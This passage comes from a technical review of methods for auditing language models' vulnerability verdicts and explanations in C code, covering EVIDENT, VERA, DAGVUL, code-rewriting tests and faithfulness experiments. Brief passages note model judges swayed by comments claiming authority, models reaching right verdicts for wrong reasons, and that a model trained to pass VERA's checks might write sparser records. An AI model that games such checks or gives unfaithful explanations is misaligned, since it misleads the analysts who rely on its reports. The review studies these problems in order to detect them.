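| Inputs keep their full range | The harness returned early if an index was too large, before it called the driver. | The harness allows every harmful combination of inputs. |
| The analysis reaches the suspect operation | An object had the wrong layout, so the analysis stopped early. | The operation can run in a harmful state. |
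| The analysis does not skip part of the reported path | A missing function pointer sent the driver down a fallback route. | A single run can visit all the points in order and carry the value between them. |

For the first check, EVIDENT compares the values each input can take just after the harness creates it with those it can take just before the driver code starts. If any values are no longer possible, the harness has narrowed the input. Limits that the driver applies come later, so they do not count.

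This check treats each input separately. Suppose a harness creates a length and a buffer size, both with their full ranges, and then returns early whenever the length exceeds the size. Each number can still take every value, so the harness could pass. But the early return excludes the combinations that cause an overflow, and if Eva tracks the relation between the two numbers, it may dismiss a real bug.

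The harness also depends on simplified versions of some kernel functions. If one of these leaves out a harmful behaviour of the real function, the three checks may not catch the omission. Li, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes the checks don't cover could still cause EVIDENT to dismiss real bugs.

#### Results on kernel drivers

The researchers tested EVIDENT with four models on the 200 kernel-driver warnings described in the previous section, and compared it with BugLens.

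| Model | False alarms dismissed by EVIDENT | Real bugs dismissed by EVIDENT | False alarms dismissed by BugLens | Real bugs dismissed by BugLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 102 | 0 | 127 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 0 | 127 | 14 |
| GLM-5.1 | 94 | 0 | 132 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78 | 0 | 28 | 4 |

EVIDENT removed between 48.8% and 63.8% of the 160 false alarms and lost none of the 40 confirmed bugs. With GPT-5.5, the systems that let the model decide had slightly higher overall accuracy but lost between 27.5% and 45.0% of the bugs.

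With GPT-5.5, someone using EVIDENT instead of BugLens would read 25 more false alarms but keep 14 more real bugs. That is fewer than two extra false alarms per bug saved, which seems a good trade for security work. In this test, 20% of the warnings were right, and the ratio would be worse for a tool with a lower rate.

Further tests with GPT-5.5 show that EVIDENT avoids dismissing real bugs mainly by requiring the model to use full ranges of input values. When the model could choose the values and there were no checks, EVIDENT dismissed 116 false alarms but also nine real bugs. In eight of these, the model had chosen too narrow a range. Requiring full ranges reduced the number of real bugs dismissed to one, and adding the checks reduced it to zero.

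The checks mattered more for the weaker models. Across the other three models, six harnesses for real bugs failed the checks and the models could not repair these harnesses, so EVIDENT kept the warnings.

The researchers also tried giving Eva's results back to GPT-5.5 and letting it make the final decision. It dismissed 98 false alarms, four fewer than EVIDENT, but it also dismissed four real bugs. In three of those four, its reasoning got C's integer rules wrong.

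The method lost none of the 40 bugs, but even if they were a random sample, its true loss rate could be as high as about 7%. The bugs were also quite similar, since 39 came from the same static analysis tool and from two groups of drivers. The researchers had also debugged the checks on harnesses for the same 200 warnings, although a different model had written those harnesses. New code may produce mistakes that the checks don't cover.

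EVIDENT's failures on false alarms are less dangerous. With GPT-5.5, it kept 58 false alarms, often for more than one reason. In 22 cases, Eva had the relevant code but its analysis was too imprecise to rule out the error, and in 21, the simplified version of a called function left out something that made the code safe. In nine, the harness started below a caller that would have rejected the harmful input. Skipping a caller's check can only add possible inputs, so it can preserve a false alarm but cannot hide a bug.

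A dismissal applies only to the build that Eva analysed. In one case the suspect code could not run because a configuration option was off. Someone who builds the kernel with that option on would need a new analysis.

The method also works only for failures that Eva can detect, such as a write past the end of an array. It could not settle the `publish` flaw, because publishing someone else's draft breaks a rule of the application, not of the programming language. EVIDENT cannot confirm a bug either, because a warning it keeps may come from a run that Eva included in its analysis but that the real program can never perform. Confirmation still requires a reproducer or other proof that the failure can happen.

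## Auditing an explanation when the true defect is unknown

When a tool flags new code, nobody has a patch or a CVE record to compare the explanation with. An auditor can still check whether the code supports each claim and whether the claims agree with each other, which Hu and colleagues call code adherence and internal consistency. If an explanation lacks either property, at least one of its claims is wrong or unsupported. An explanation with both can still miss the real defect if its claims are true but irrelevant.

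### Asking a second model

The cheapest way to audit an explanation is to have another language model check it against the code. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on automated code review comments at the software company Atlassian. It treats a comment as a set of claims and classifies it as hallucinated if the code change does not support at least one of them. In the paper's example, a comment warns of SQL injection in a change that makes a program fetch a user's details in the background. The comment is hallucinated because the change contains no database query.

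The judge reached an F1 score of 0.85 and cost about one cent on average. Its assessments matched developers' reactions to real comments about 67% of the time.

An explanation can be true, however, even when the visible code doesn't support it. If the function that fetches the user builds its query unsafely, a warning about SQL injection is true even though nothing in the change supports it. Risse and colleagues found that many vulnerabilities depend on code elsewhere. A strict judge that saw only the flagged function would have to reject a complete explanation of any such vulnerability.

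*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) also found that comments claiming authority or declaring the code correct made model judges more likely to accept wrong code. Every judge tested had such biases in all five programming languages studied.

Two studies outside programming found similar problems with explanations. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), judges rated whether explanations of a system's decision to deny a request gave the correct reasons. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings separated faithful explanations from unfaithful ones little better than chance. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that judges changed their verdicts on answers to questions about images when only the accompanying explanations changed.

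### How VERA checks a record

VERA (Vulnerability Explanation Reasoning Auditor), which Hu and colleagues published in October 2026, does most of its checking with fixed rules. The rules require a regular format, so the model that flags the code fills in the four-block record described in the first section instead of writing prose.

The record follows the memory states NULL, ALLOC and FREED. To show a use after free, it has to contain these events for one block of memory, in this order:

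$$\text{NULL} \xrightarrow{\text{allocate}} \text{ALLOC} \xrightarrow{\text{free}} \text{FREED} \xrightarrow{\text{access}} \text{use after free}$$

Block 1 gives the variables, the operations, the starting states and any aliases, which are other pointers to the same memory. Block 2 gives each path in the trace a label and a condition. VERA then runs eight checks, one for each way such a record can fail.

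| Stage | Failure mode | What VERA checks | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scope error | Block 1 lists the relevant variables and operations, invents none, and gives possible starting states. | Rules |
| 2 | External assumption | No claim relies on something the visible code does not establish, such as what a caller guarantees. | Model |
| 3 | Path fabrication | Every path label in the trace is on the list of paths. | Rules |
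| 4 | Dead code reliance | No step happens in code that obviously cannot run, such as a block under `if (0)`. | Rules |
| 5 | Incomplete trace | The trace includes every listed operation on the variables it follows. | Rules |
| 6 | State transition error | Each state change fits the operation, and the order fits the code. | Rules |
| 7 | Alias error | Pointers to the same memory change state together. | Model |
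| 8 | Inconsistent verdict | The trace supports the CWE judgements, and they support the verdict. | Rules, plus a model that compares the written rationale with the trace |

The rules work on uncompiled source code. They recognise standard memory functions such as `malloc` and `free`, but not everything a project's own functions might do. If the evidence lies outside the visible code, VERA issues a warning instead of an error. A record with only warnings has "minor errors", and one that fails any check outright has "major errors", even if its verdict is right.

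### The evict_entry example

The cache function from the first section, `evict_entry`, shows how the checks work together. The stale comment beside its call to `cache_remove` reads "removes entry e", which the model took to mean that the call frees `e`. The field `e->refs` counts the parts of the program that still use the entry.

| Operation | State of `e` in the program | State of `e` in the model's record |
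|---|---|---|
| `cache_lookup` returns `e` | ALLOC | ALLOC |
| `cache_remove` runs | ALLOC | FREED |
| The function lowers `e->refs` | ALLOC, so the access is safe | FREED, reported as a use after free |
| The function frees `e->name` and `e` if the count is zero | FREED | Missing |
| The function logs `e->name` | FREED if the count was zero, so this is the real flaw | Missing |

The explanation fails three checks. It fails the scope check because Block 1 omits two calls to `free` and a later access that appear in the code. It fails the assumption check because nothing in the code supports the claim that `cache_remove` frees `e`. It fails the state check because it changes the state from ALLOC to FREED at that call, where no release happens.

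The trace check passes because it only compares the trace with Block 1, which is missing the same operations. The verdict check should pass too, because the record's conclusion, a use after free, follows from its false premise that the code accesses freed memory.

The same comment misled a model judge that read a prose version of the explanation. But the example suits VERA well, because the body of `cache_remove` is visible and the real releases use the standard function. If the call were visible but the body were not, neither VERA nor a human reader could tell whether the model's claim was false.

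### What people found in free-text explanations

Hu and colleagues motivate the record with a manual audit of explanations written in ordinary prose. Two security experts read four models' explanations for all 64 use-after-free pairs in the SVEN dataset. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) reports 128 functions in this category. The experts checked the verdict, any outside knowledge the model cited, such as a CVE record, and whether the reasoning relied on assumptions that the visible code could not confirm.

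| Model | Right verdicts (of all responses) | Cited outside knowledge (of all responses) | Wrong outside claims (of outside claims) | Unverifiable assumptions (of all responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 2% | Too few to calculate | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 0% | – | 28% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 0% | – | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 44% | 61% | 34% |

The paper's abstract gives a different figure of about 60% for the share of correct verdicts that come with fabricated or unverifiable claims. None of the columns measures this share. The 61% covers outside claims by a single model and the last column covers all responses, and both include correct and incorrect verdicts.

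Converting the percentages to rough counts helps test whether 60% is possible. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge in about 56 responses. Assuming one claim in each, about 34 of those claims were wrong, and about 44 responses contained an unverifiable assumption. Even if no response had both problems, only about 168 of the four models' 512 responses, or 33%, had either one. The models gave about 288 correct verdicts. If all 168 problem responses had correct verdicts, 58% of correct verdicts would have come with a problem, but no wrong verdict would have. About a third is more believable for these two kinds of problem.

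Other mistakes were more common. The models gave the right CWE type for only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions, and flagged both versions of the code in 33% to 58% of the pairs.

The experts' judgements are also open to question. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged both versions of a Linux function, `kvm_ioctl_create_device`, and cited CVE-2019-6974. Hu and colleagues present the citation as an error because, they say, this CVE is a reference-counting defect and not a use after free. But NVD's *CVE-2019-6974 Detail* describes a reference-counting mistake in that function that leads to a use after free, and lists CWE-416 (use after free) among its types.

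Openwall's *CVE request Kernel* (2017), a security mailing list message, describes an earlier use-after-free in the same function. If the pair comes from the 2019 fix, the model cited the right record and was wrong only in flagging the patched version. If the pair comes from the earlier fix, the patched version presumably still had the 2019 flaw, and the model may have been right about both versions.

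The paper's example of an unverifiable assumption is more instructive. `disk_seqf_stop` is a Linux function that cleans up after a read. Claude Sonnet 5 called the code safe because, by convention, the kernel always passes the function a valid `seqf`, the structure that keeps track of the read. Nossum (2016), in *block*, the patch for a flaw in this function, explains how it fails:

1. The first read allocates an object and stores its address in `seqf->private`.
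2. `disk_seqf_stop` frees the object but leaves the old address in place.
3. The next read tries to allocate a new object and fails.
4. `disk_seqf_stop` runs anyway and uses the old address.

The bad address is in one of `seqf`'s fields, so `seqf` itself can be valid throughout. An auditor could therefore confirm the model's assumption and still miss a flaw that, according to NVD, let local users gain privileges. A comment in the function warns that the function runs even after a failed start. Ignoring comments would have helped with `evict_entry`, but here the comment contained the precondition that mattered.

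### Planting errors to test the auditor

Measuring how many errors VERA misses requires records whose errors are already known. To create them, Hu and colleagues took records by Claude Sonnet 5 in which VERA had found no errors, or only minor ones, and damaged them with 13 kinds of edit. These included deleting a step from the trace, reversing the order of two state changes, and inserting an unsupported assumption. This produced about 2,770 damaged records across five types of memory and resource flaw.

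An edit counts as found only if the check designed for it fails. The researchers ignored errors present before the edit. They also counted how often a check failed on records damaged in some other way. The table shows the lowest and highest results across the five flaw types.

| Check | Judge model | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Path labels | None | 100% |
| State changes | None | 100% |
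| Verdict consistency | Mostly rules | 100% |
| Dead code | None | 44–91% |
| Trace omissions | None | 59–71% |
| Scope | None | 53–68% |
| Unsupported assumptions | GPT-4.1 | 20–47% |
| Unsupported assumptions | DeepSeek-V3 | 41–55% |
| Unsupported assumptions | Mistral Large | 90–100% |
| Aliases | GPT-4.1 | 17–33% |
| Aliases | DeepSeek-V3 | 17–83% |
| Aliases | Mistral Large | 50–100% |

The rules failed a record for the wrong reason at most 5% of the time. Models that did all eight checks on the same records were less dependable. GPT-4.1 found none of the misordered state changes in the use-after-free records, while Mistral Large found almost everything but wrongly failed up to 26% of records on some checks.

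The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. A program that looks up each path label in a list will notice any label that is missing from it, and undeclared labels are a rare mistake in real records. The researchers used the three judge models to list the errors in 3,000 undamaged records, and 91% of the path errors listed were vague conditions. As described, the path check compares only labels, so it cannot detect a vague or wrong condition.

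Omissions are harder for the rules to detect because doing so requires a complete list of what should be there. VERA limits that list to operations it can identify with certainty, which keeps false alarms low. The paper's text reports 91.5% for the trace check, but its results by flaw type are all between 59% and 71%.

#### Assumed preconditions often get through

Most preconditions that an explanation takes for granted fall under the assumption check, where two of the three judge models missed about half or more of the planted ones. Suppose 300 of 1,000 explanations rest on an unsupported assumption, a share within the range the manual audit found. At GPT-4.1's rates for use after free, 859 explanations would pass the check and 201 of those would still contain such an assumption, so passing would lower the risk only from 30% to 23%.

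Using Mistral Large would lower the share to about 1%, and its false alarm rate on this check was no worse than the other judges'. It was the newest of the three judges, so the weakness may be in older models rather than in the task. Hu and colleagues, however, regard the distinction between supported and unsupported claims as inherently ambiguous and don't consider any version of this check reliable.

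Three judges listed the errors they found in the same 3,000 real records. One reported 421 unsupported assumptions, another 874 and the third 2,972. A planted assumption is a sentence added to an otherwise sound record, so it may be easier to spot than an assumption on which the whole explanation depends.

Showing that an assumption is unsupported also does not show whether it is true. For example, the models correctly flagged 75% of flaws in which a program never releases a resource, such as an open file, but they also flagged 73% of the safe functions, because the release often happens in code they were not given. Some records cited operations that do not exist in the code. VERA can reject the invented operation, but someone still has to check the rest of the project to find out whether the resource leaks.

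### Right verdicts and wrong verdicts fail equally often

Hu and colleagues then ran VERA on undamaged records from six models, covering 851 patched pairs. They expected fewer errors in records with correct verdicts, but found almost no difference. The state check failed for 39% of records in both groups. The scope check failed for 51% of records with correct verdicts and 48% of those with incorrect ones, and the verdict check failed for 64% and 59%.

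The researchers conclude that models often reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. That is plausible, because the verdicts in their manual audit were correct only 46% to 60% of the time, and many of the correct ones must have been luck.

The same numbers undermine one suggested use of VERA, filtering out bad reports before an analyst reads them. Discarding every record that failed the verdict check would remove 64% of the right verdicts and 59% of the wrong ones, leaving a slightly smaller share of right verdicts than before. VERA is better suited to showing an analyst which line of an explanation to check first.

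Many of the errors seem to come from the code's general appearance, not from the flaw. Both versions of a patched pair failed the verdict check in at least half of the pairs, compared with about 38% if failures were independent. One would expect this if the models write nearly the same record for both versions because the code is nearly the same.

### Testing the 87% comparison

In Hu and colleagues' paper, a model judge reading free-text explanations missed 86.8% of the errors that VERA found with its rule-based checks. They take this as evidence that mistakes are harder to find in prose, but there are several reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

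This comparison counts anything VERA's rules reject as an error, and no person confirmed those errors. Any false alarm by VERA therefore counts as a miss by the judge. VERA's low false alarm rates in the planted-error test are somewhat reassuring, but that test left out errors already present in the records, which are the kind this comparison examines.

The two auditors also read different texts. The free-text judge read a prose explanation, while VERA read a record that the model had produced on request. Some errors are possible only in a record, such as using an undeclared path label, because prose has no path labels. Leaving out an irrelevant pointer is good writing in prose but counts as a scope error in a record. Having to fill in dozens of fields may also change how a model reasons or lead it to make clerical mistakes.

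In one record for `disk_seqf_stop`, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the pointer `iter` the state NULL, used it in the next step, and still concluded that the function had no null pointer dereference. VERA caught the contradiction, which the judge missed. But the code in Nossum's patch uses `iter` only after checking that it is not null, so the model's conclusion was correct and its error was in tracking the pointer's state.

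Contradictions between the reasoning and the verdict account for much of the gap. VERA found them in 65% of the records in this comparison, while the judges found them in at most 5% of the prose explanations, even when prompted to look for them. Yet the same judges usually noticed contradictions planted in records. Contradictions may be very hard to spot in prose, or the record format may create many of them. Having people read both versions for the same functions would help decide between these possibilities.

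The 86.8% is also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. For each judge model, Hu and colleagues report how often VERA and the free-text judge agreed on whether an explanation contained any error. With GPT-4.1, both found an error in 32% of cases and they disagreed in 61%. Even if VERA alone had found the error in every disagreement, the judge would have missed 61 of every 93 explanations in which VERA found an error, or 66%. The same calculation gives at most 78% for DeepSeek-V3 and 59% for Mistral Large. The 86.8% may count each failed check separately.

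When the researchers asked about the eight failure modes one by one instead of using the general prompt, the judges found some error in nearly every explanation. The two prompts led to different conclusions for 57% to 76% of the explanations. So a free-text judge is unreliable with either prompt, but the comparison does not show that VERA finds seven times as many real mistakes.

VERA can check only what a model writes down, so a sparse record can look sounder than a thorough one because it contains fewer claims to reject. Hu and colleagues observed this with smaller models. A model trained to pass the checks might learn to write less.

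### Making each step cite earlier steps

Lu and colleagues' DAGVUL instead has the model write its explanation as a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps connected by arrows that never form a loop. The graph begins with literal facts from the code, such as the size of a buffer. Each later inference must cite the steps it relies on by number and name the kind of analysis that connects them. The graph ends in one or more conclusions, each either confirming a flaw or explaining why the code is safe.

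If $\mathrm{pa}(v)$ is the set of steps that step $v$ cites, the model may write $v$ at position $t$ only if

$$\mathrm{pa}(v) \subseteq \{v_1, \dots, v_{t-1}\}$$

so every cited step must already exist. A graph is closed if every line of reasoning that starts from a code fact reaches a conclusion.

These rules exclude circular arguments and let a reader trace a conclusion to its stated grounds. They do not ensure that a fact is true, that an inference follows from the steps it cites, or that the graph includes the fact that matters. The mistake in `evict_entry` can be written without breaking any of them. One step quotes the comment "removes entry e", the next cites it and infers that `e` is free, and a third cites both and reports a use after free. A reader can find the bad inference quickly, but the rules will not reject it.

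Lu and colleagues therefore train their models on content as well. They first trained small models on 8,157 example graphs, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from a score. One part of the score depends on whether the graph is closed, which a rule can check. For the other part, DeepSeek-R1 compares the conclusion with a reference account. Training required thousands of these accounts, though the finished model can write an explanation without one.

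The test used 57 vulnerable and 57 patched samples, with a model judge comparing explanations to reference accounts. The published percentages for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, correspond to these counts:

| Method | Vulnerable samples correctly explained | False alarms on patched samples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 31 | 27 |
| Step-by-step prose | 44 | 33 |
| Step-by-step prose, trained on examples | 49 | 46 |
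| Graph, no training | 32 | 17 |
| Graph, trained on examples | 32 | 12 |
| DAGVUL (graph, examples and reinforcement learning) | 33 | 3 |

DAGVUL had the highest adjusted F1 of these methods, at 71%, compared with 66% for untrained step-by-step prose. It correctly explained 11 fewer flaws than the prose did, but scored higher because it raised 30 fewer false alarms. This could suit an analyst with too many reports to read, but someone searching for every flaw might prefer the prose.

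A small Llama model that also received the flaw type did better. It correctly explained 43 flaws with nine false alarms, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's best result with that prompt was the same number of correct explanations with 13 false alarms.

When the reward covered only structure and left out the part of the score that depends on the reference account, Qwen3-8B's adjusted F1 was 60%, lower than before reinforcement learning. Even 60% overstates the model's performance, because Lu and colleagues exclude answers without a usable conclusion, and their percentages are consistent with scoring only 73 of the 114 samples. Training with the full score raised the share of closed graphs from 33% to 73%, so more than a quarter of the explanations still contained reasoning that never reached a conclusion.

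Asking an ordinary model for a graph is also not enough. Lu and colleagues tried this with six models and two prompts, without extra training, and graphs produced a higher adjusted F1 than step-by-step prose in only five of the 12 comparisons. With graphs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 71% to 75% when it received only the code, but fell from 71% to 68% when it also received the flaw type.

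## Changing the code to see whether the explanation follows

An auditor can also test an explanation by changing the code and asking the model again. If the explanation depends on the defect it names, it should disappear when the auditor fixes that defect, but stay the same when the auditor only renames variables or changes the layout, since those edits don't change what the program does.

The memcached function `get_conn_text` shows why both tests are useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 blamed `sprintf` for the flaw, but the real fault was the limit on `strncpy`. Renaming variables would leave the mistaken explanation just as plausible, so the model might well repeat it. The patch fixes the flaw without changing `sprintf`, so if the model gave the same explanation for the patched code, that would suggest the explanation had never described the known flaw.

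| Change to the code | The explanation stays | The explanation disappears or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the known defect | The explanation is wrong, the model did not recognise the fix, or the code has another flaw. | The explanation may depend on the defect, or the model may have reacted to something else in the patch. |
| Rename or rearrange the code without changing its behaviour | The explanation does not depend on the features that changed. It may still be wrong. | The explanation depends partly on irrelevant features, or the new version is harder to analyse. |

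### Fixing the defect

Lu and colleagues ran the first of these tests on ten models and 114 patched pairs. A model passed on a pair if it correctly explained the flaw in the vulnerable version and recognised that the patched version no longer had it. Every model passed on fewer than 30% of the pairs. DREA's best pair score was higher, at 42%, but that score required only correct verdicts, not correct explanations.

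The researchers conclude that a model that correctly identifies a flaw fails to understand the fix more than 70% of the time. That doesn't follow, because a model can also fail a pair by getting the vulnerable version wrong. For example, if a model correctly explains 45% of the vulnerable versions and passes 27% of the pairs, it recognises the fix in 60% of the cases where it understood the flaw (27 of every 45) and fails to in 40%.

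The test is harder to interpret when the patched code contains another flaw, as `nntp_fetch_headers` does. If the model still flags the code, someone has to check whether it gives the same cause and whether the patch should have removed that cause.

A patch can also include visible changes, such as an extra `if`, that make code look safer whether or not they fix anything. *SV-TrustEval-C* (Li, Branco and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with variants of small C programs in which similar-looking control statements lead to the safe code, the vulnerable code or neither. Models had to predict the effect of each change. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, was right 45% of the time, or 63% after seeing worked examples. These models are now old, but the method could still test whether a model reacts to the presence of a check or to what the check does.

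### Training on patched code

Developers often fine-tune models to detect vulnerabilities, training an existing model further on examples of the task. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrapEval, an evaluation of whether fine-tuning teaches models what causes flaws or just what vulnerable functions tend to look like.

They built two datasets around the same 24,747 vulnerable C and C++ functions. One adds 19,418 patched versions, and the other adds the same number of unrelated safe functions. They fine-tuned five open models with seven or eight billion parameters on each dataset, once to give only a verdict and once to explain it as well. GPT-5.4 wrote the example explanations used in training, with access to the correct answers.

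Separating vulnerable functions from unrelated code was fairly easy. After training on that task with verdicts only, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the vulnerable functions and 24% of the safe ones. But it flagged 94% of the safe functions when they were patched versions of vulnerable ones. Its F1 score on that test was still 72%, but flagging every function would score about 73%.

The table shows how often Llama flagged each version in the patched-code test after each kind of training.

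| Safe code used in training | Trained to explain? | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched functions flagged | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated functions | No | 97.0% | 94.4% | 2.6 |
| Unrelated functions | Yes | 69.4% | 64.6% | 4.8 |
| Patched versions | No | 77.7% | 67.6% | 10.0 |
| Patched versions | Yes | 59.8% | 54.0% | 5.9 |

Training Llama to explain its verdicts reduced its false alarm rate from 94% to 65%, which Huang and colleagues present as a significant improvement. But Llama also flagged far fewer vulnerable functions, so it became only slightly better at telling them from patched ones. Training on patched code helped more, but the difference in how often it flagged the two was still at most ten points.

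The 94% figure probably overstates the problem for new code. The two datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, but Llama flagged 85% of them in one test and 97% in the other. The researchers may have split each dataset into training and test sets separately. If so, Llama would have been trained on many of the vulnerable functions in the patched-code test. A model that has memorized a vulnerable function would probably flag the nearly identical patched version too. The bottom two rows avoid this overlap because the researchers put both versions of each function in the same set.

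The verdict-only models also did better when the patch changed more of the code. Qwen3-8B's F1 score was 50% on the most similar pairs and 63% on the least similar. This is weak evidence that the models rely on superficial differences, because a small fix is harder for anyone to notice and the overall correlation was tiny, between −0.03 and −0.07 for the five models.

Models that explained their verdicts often failed to follow the effect of a fix. Huang and colleagues used another model to classify these mistakes. When Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on unrelated code and tested on patched pairs, misreading which lines could run accounted for 32% of its false alarms but only 6% of the flaws it missed.

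### Rewriting the code without changing its behaviour

For the rewriting test, Lu and colleagues used 100 programs, 20 for each of five CWE types, from the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of small artificial programs with known flaws. They removed hints such as comments marking the flaw and suggestive function names. They then applied 26 kinds of change that preserve a program's behaviour, including renaming variables and inserting code that never runs, but left the lines containing the root cause unchanged. Every rewritten program had to compile, and two researchers checked that it still behaved the same way.

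The table shows the adjusted F1 scores, which count a flaw as found only if the explanation gives the right cause.

| Model | Original, type not given | Rewritten, type not given | Original, type given | Rewritten, type given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 53.5% | 26.8% | 62.0% | 47.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 89.1% | 72.1% | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 22.9% | 96.0% | 80.0% |
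| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 24.1% | 51.5% | 57.8% |

The researchers report that average scores fell by 26.7 percentage points without the flaw type and 14.5 points with it, which are drops of half and almost a quarter from the original scores.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model whose score rose, and only when it was given the flaw type. Lu and colleagues found that it had recognised the artificial changes, and suggest that its training may have prepared it for them. But the published percentages imply that its false alarms rose from 25 to 49, so it flagged nearly every safe program. It also correctly explained more flaws, 41 of 52 instead of 26 of 50. The higher score therefore seems to come mainly from flagging more code, perhaps because the changes made the code look strange.

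Lu and colleagues argue that any fall must come from reliance on irrelevant features, since the flaw itself has not changed. However, extra code can make a program harder for both people and models to follow. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 46 points when it was not told the flaw type but only 16 when it was, so part of its difficulty was probably working out what to look for. It is also unclear whether the original scores were measured before or after hints were removed. If before, losing the hints may explain some of the fall.

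Milder changes had less effect in TrapEval. Huang and colleagues tried seven such changes, including new names, extra spaces, irrelevant comments and unused functions. F1 scores fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for verdict-only models, but mostly by no more than about one point for models that explained their verdicts. But an F1 score can stay the same while individual verdicts change, if the gains and losses cancel out. The scores also don't measure whether the explanations changed.

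High accuracy on ordinary code doesn't guarantee stability either. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, found little correlation between accuracy and stability in vulnerability detection. It compared only seven models, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Current agents are also sensitive to how developers write code. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, collected 21 kinds of change programmers commonly make, such as moving repeated lines into a shared function. They applied these changes to real projects and used tests to check that each program behaved as before and still had its known vulnerability. The agents had to find the flaw and produce an input that crashed the vulnerable version but not the patched one.

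Across nine combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate fell from 32.8% to 19.1%. For GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex, it fell from 63.3% to 36.8%. In a sample of that agent's failures, 80% ended with the agent stopping at an input that triggered no vulnerability, and 20% ended with it running out of budget.

The fall may be as large as it is partly because of the choice of tasks. Zhu and colleagues used only flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had already found in the original code, so changing the code was more likely to make the task harder than easier. The study also measured whether agents could build working inputs, not whether their explanations were correct. An agent could explain a flaw correctly and still fail to build an input that triggers it.

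### Verdicts that follow simple code metrics

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the irrelevant features that affect verdicts. They described each function using only 23 numbers, such as how many local variables it has and how deeply its loops are nested. A classifier trained on these numbers had an F1 score of 20.3% on the PrimeVul dataset, compared with 20.7% for UniXcoder, the best language model they tested. The number of local variables alone was enough to reach more than 90% of the classifier's score.

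Similar scores do not prove that the language models use similar information. Weissberg and colleagues therefore took neighbouring versions of each function from its project's history and compared the change in the model's prediction with the change in the 23 metrics. They summarised the relationship with a standard measure, $R^2$. Let $p_i$ be how far the prediction moved for function $i$, $m_i$ how far the metrics would lead one to expect it to move, and $\bar{p}$ the average movement. Then:

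$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (p_i - m_i)^2}{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}$$ A value of 1 means that the metrics account for all the variation in how predictions shifted, and 0 means that they account for none.

The result was 0.42 for UniXcoder, 0.38 for PDBERT and 0.25 for LineVul, all small models. It was close to zero for two larger models, CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2. The larger models were no better at finding vulnerabilities, so Weissberg and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that these models rely on other simple features.

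Unlike renaming variables, which should never change a verdict, real edits can add or remove flaws, so some of the shifts in the small models' predictions may have been justified. The study shows that a feature such as the size of a function can influence a verdict, but all five models were classifiers that give no explanations, so it doesn't show that this happens in models that do.

### Evidence on faithfulness

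If a model explained its verdict faithfully and completely, an irrelevant change to the code would not affect the verdict. Let $E(x)$ be 1 if code $x$ contains the defect that the model describes and 0 otherwise, and suppose the verdict $Y(x)$ depends only on $E(x)$. If $x'$ is a rewritten version with the same behaviour, then

$$E(x) = E(x') \implies Y(x) = Y(x')$$

A different verdict for $x'$ therefore means that something besides the stated defect influenced the model. That could be chance, since models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester should also run the unchanged code several times. The defect could also be harder to find in $x'$, just as a person who honestly explains a bug in tidy code might miss it in a messy version. So a changed verdict does not show that the model made up its stated reason.

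A stable explanation can also be false, because a model could wrongly identify `sprintf` as the cause no matter how the code is written.

A more direct test of faithfulness is to fix the cause the model stated, even if it is the wrong one. In `get_conn_text`, a tester could replace `sprintf` with `snprintf`, using a suitable limit, and leave the faulty `strncpy` alone. If the model had flagged the function only because of `sprintf`, it should now call the code safe, although the vulnerability remains. If it still flags the code, the tester needs to find out whether it has found a new reason or had never relied on the old one. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes this general approach, in which researchers change the factors a model called decisive and check whether its answer changes accordingly.

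Another method changes the reasoning instead of the code. *LIFT* (2025), which presents a way to train models to reason more faithfully, replaces one step of the reasoning and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes:

$$\text{faithfulness}(r_i) = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer, $r$ the original reasoning and $r^{(i)}$ the reasoning with step $i$ altered. If one step in a model's reasoning is that `sprintf` could overflow a buffer, a tester could replace it with the claim that the text always fits. If the model is still just as likely to answer "vulnerable", the original step probably had little influence on the verdict.

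Direct tests of this kind are rare for vulnerability explanations. The closest is an experiment by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with reasoning that identifies a vulnerability. They then suppressed that pattern while the model analysed 59 pieces of code.

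The intervention changed 15 of the 59 verdicts, whereas suppressing random patterns changed between 5 and 11. The model's reasoning had originally identified a vulnerability in 27 cases, and after the intervention it no longer did so in 13 of them. Running the model twice without the intervention produced identical text, so ordinary variation between runs does not explain the changes.

The experiment gives some evidence that the reasoning and the verdict share an internal cause, but the tested pattern's effect on verdicts was only slightly larger than that of the most disruptive random pattern. Because the tested pattern represents identifying a vulnerability in general, the experiment also cannot show whether the verdict depended on `sprintf` when a model's explanation cites `sprintf`.

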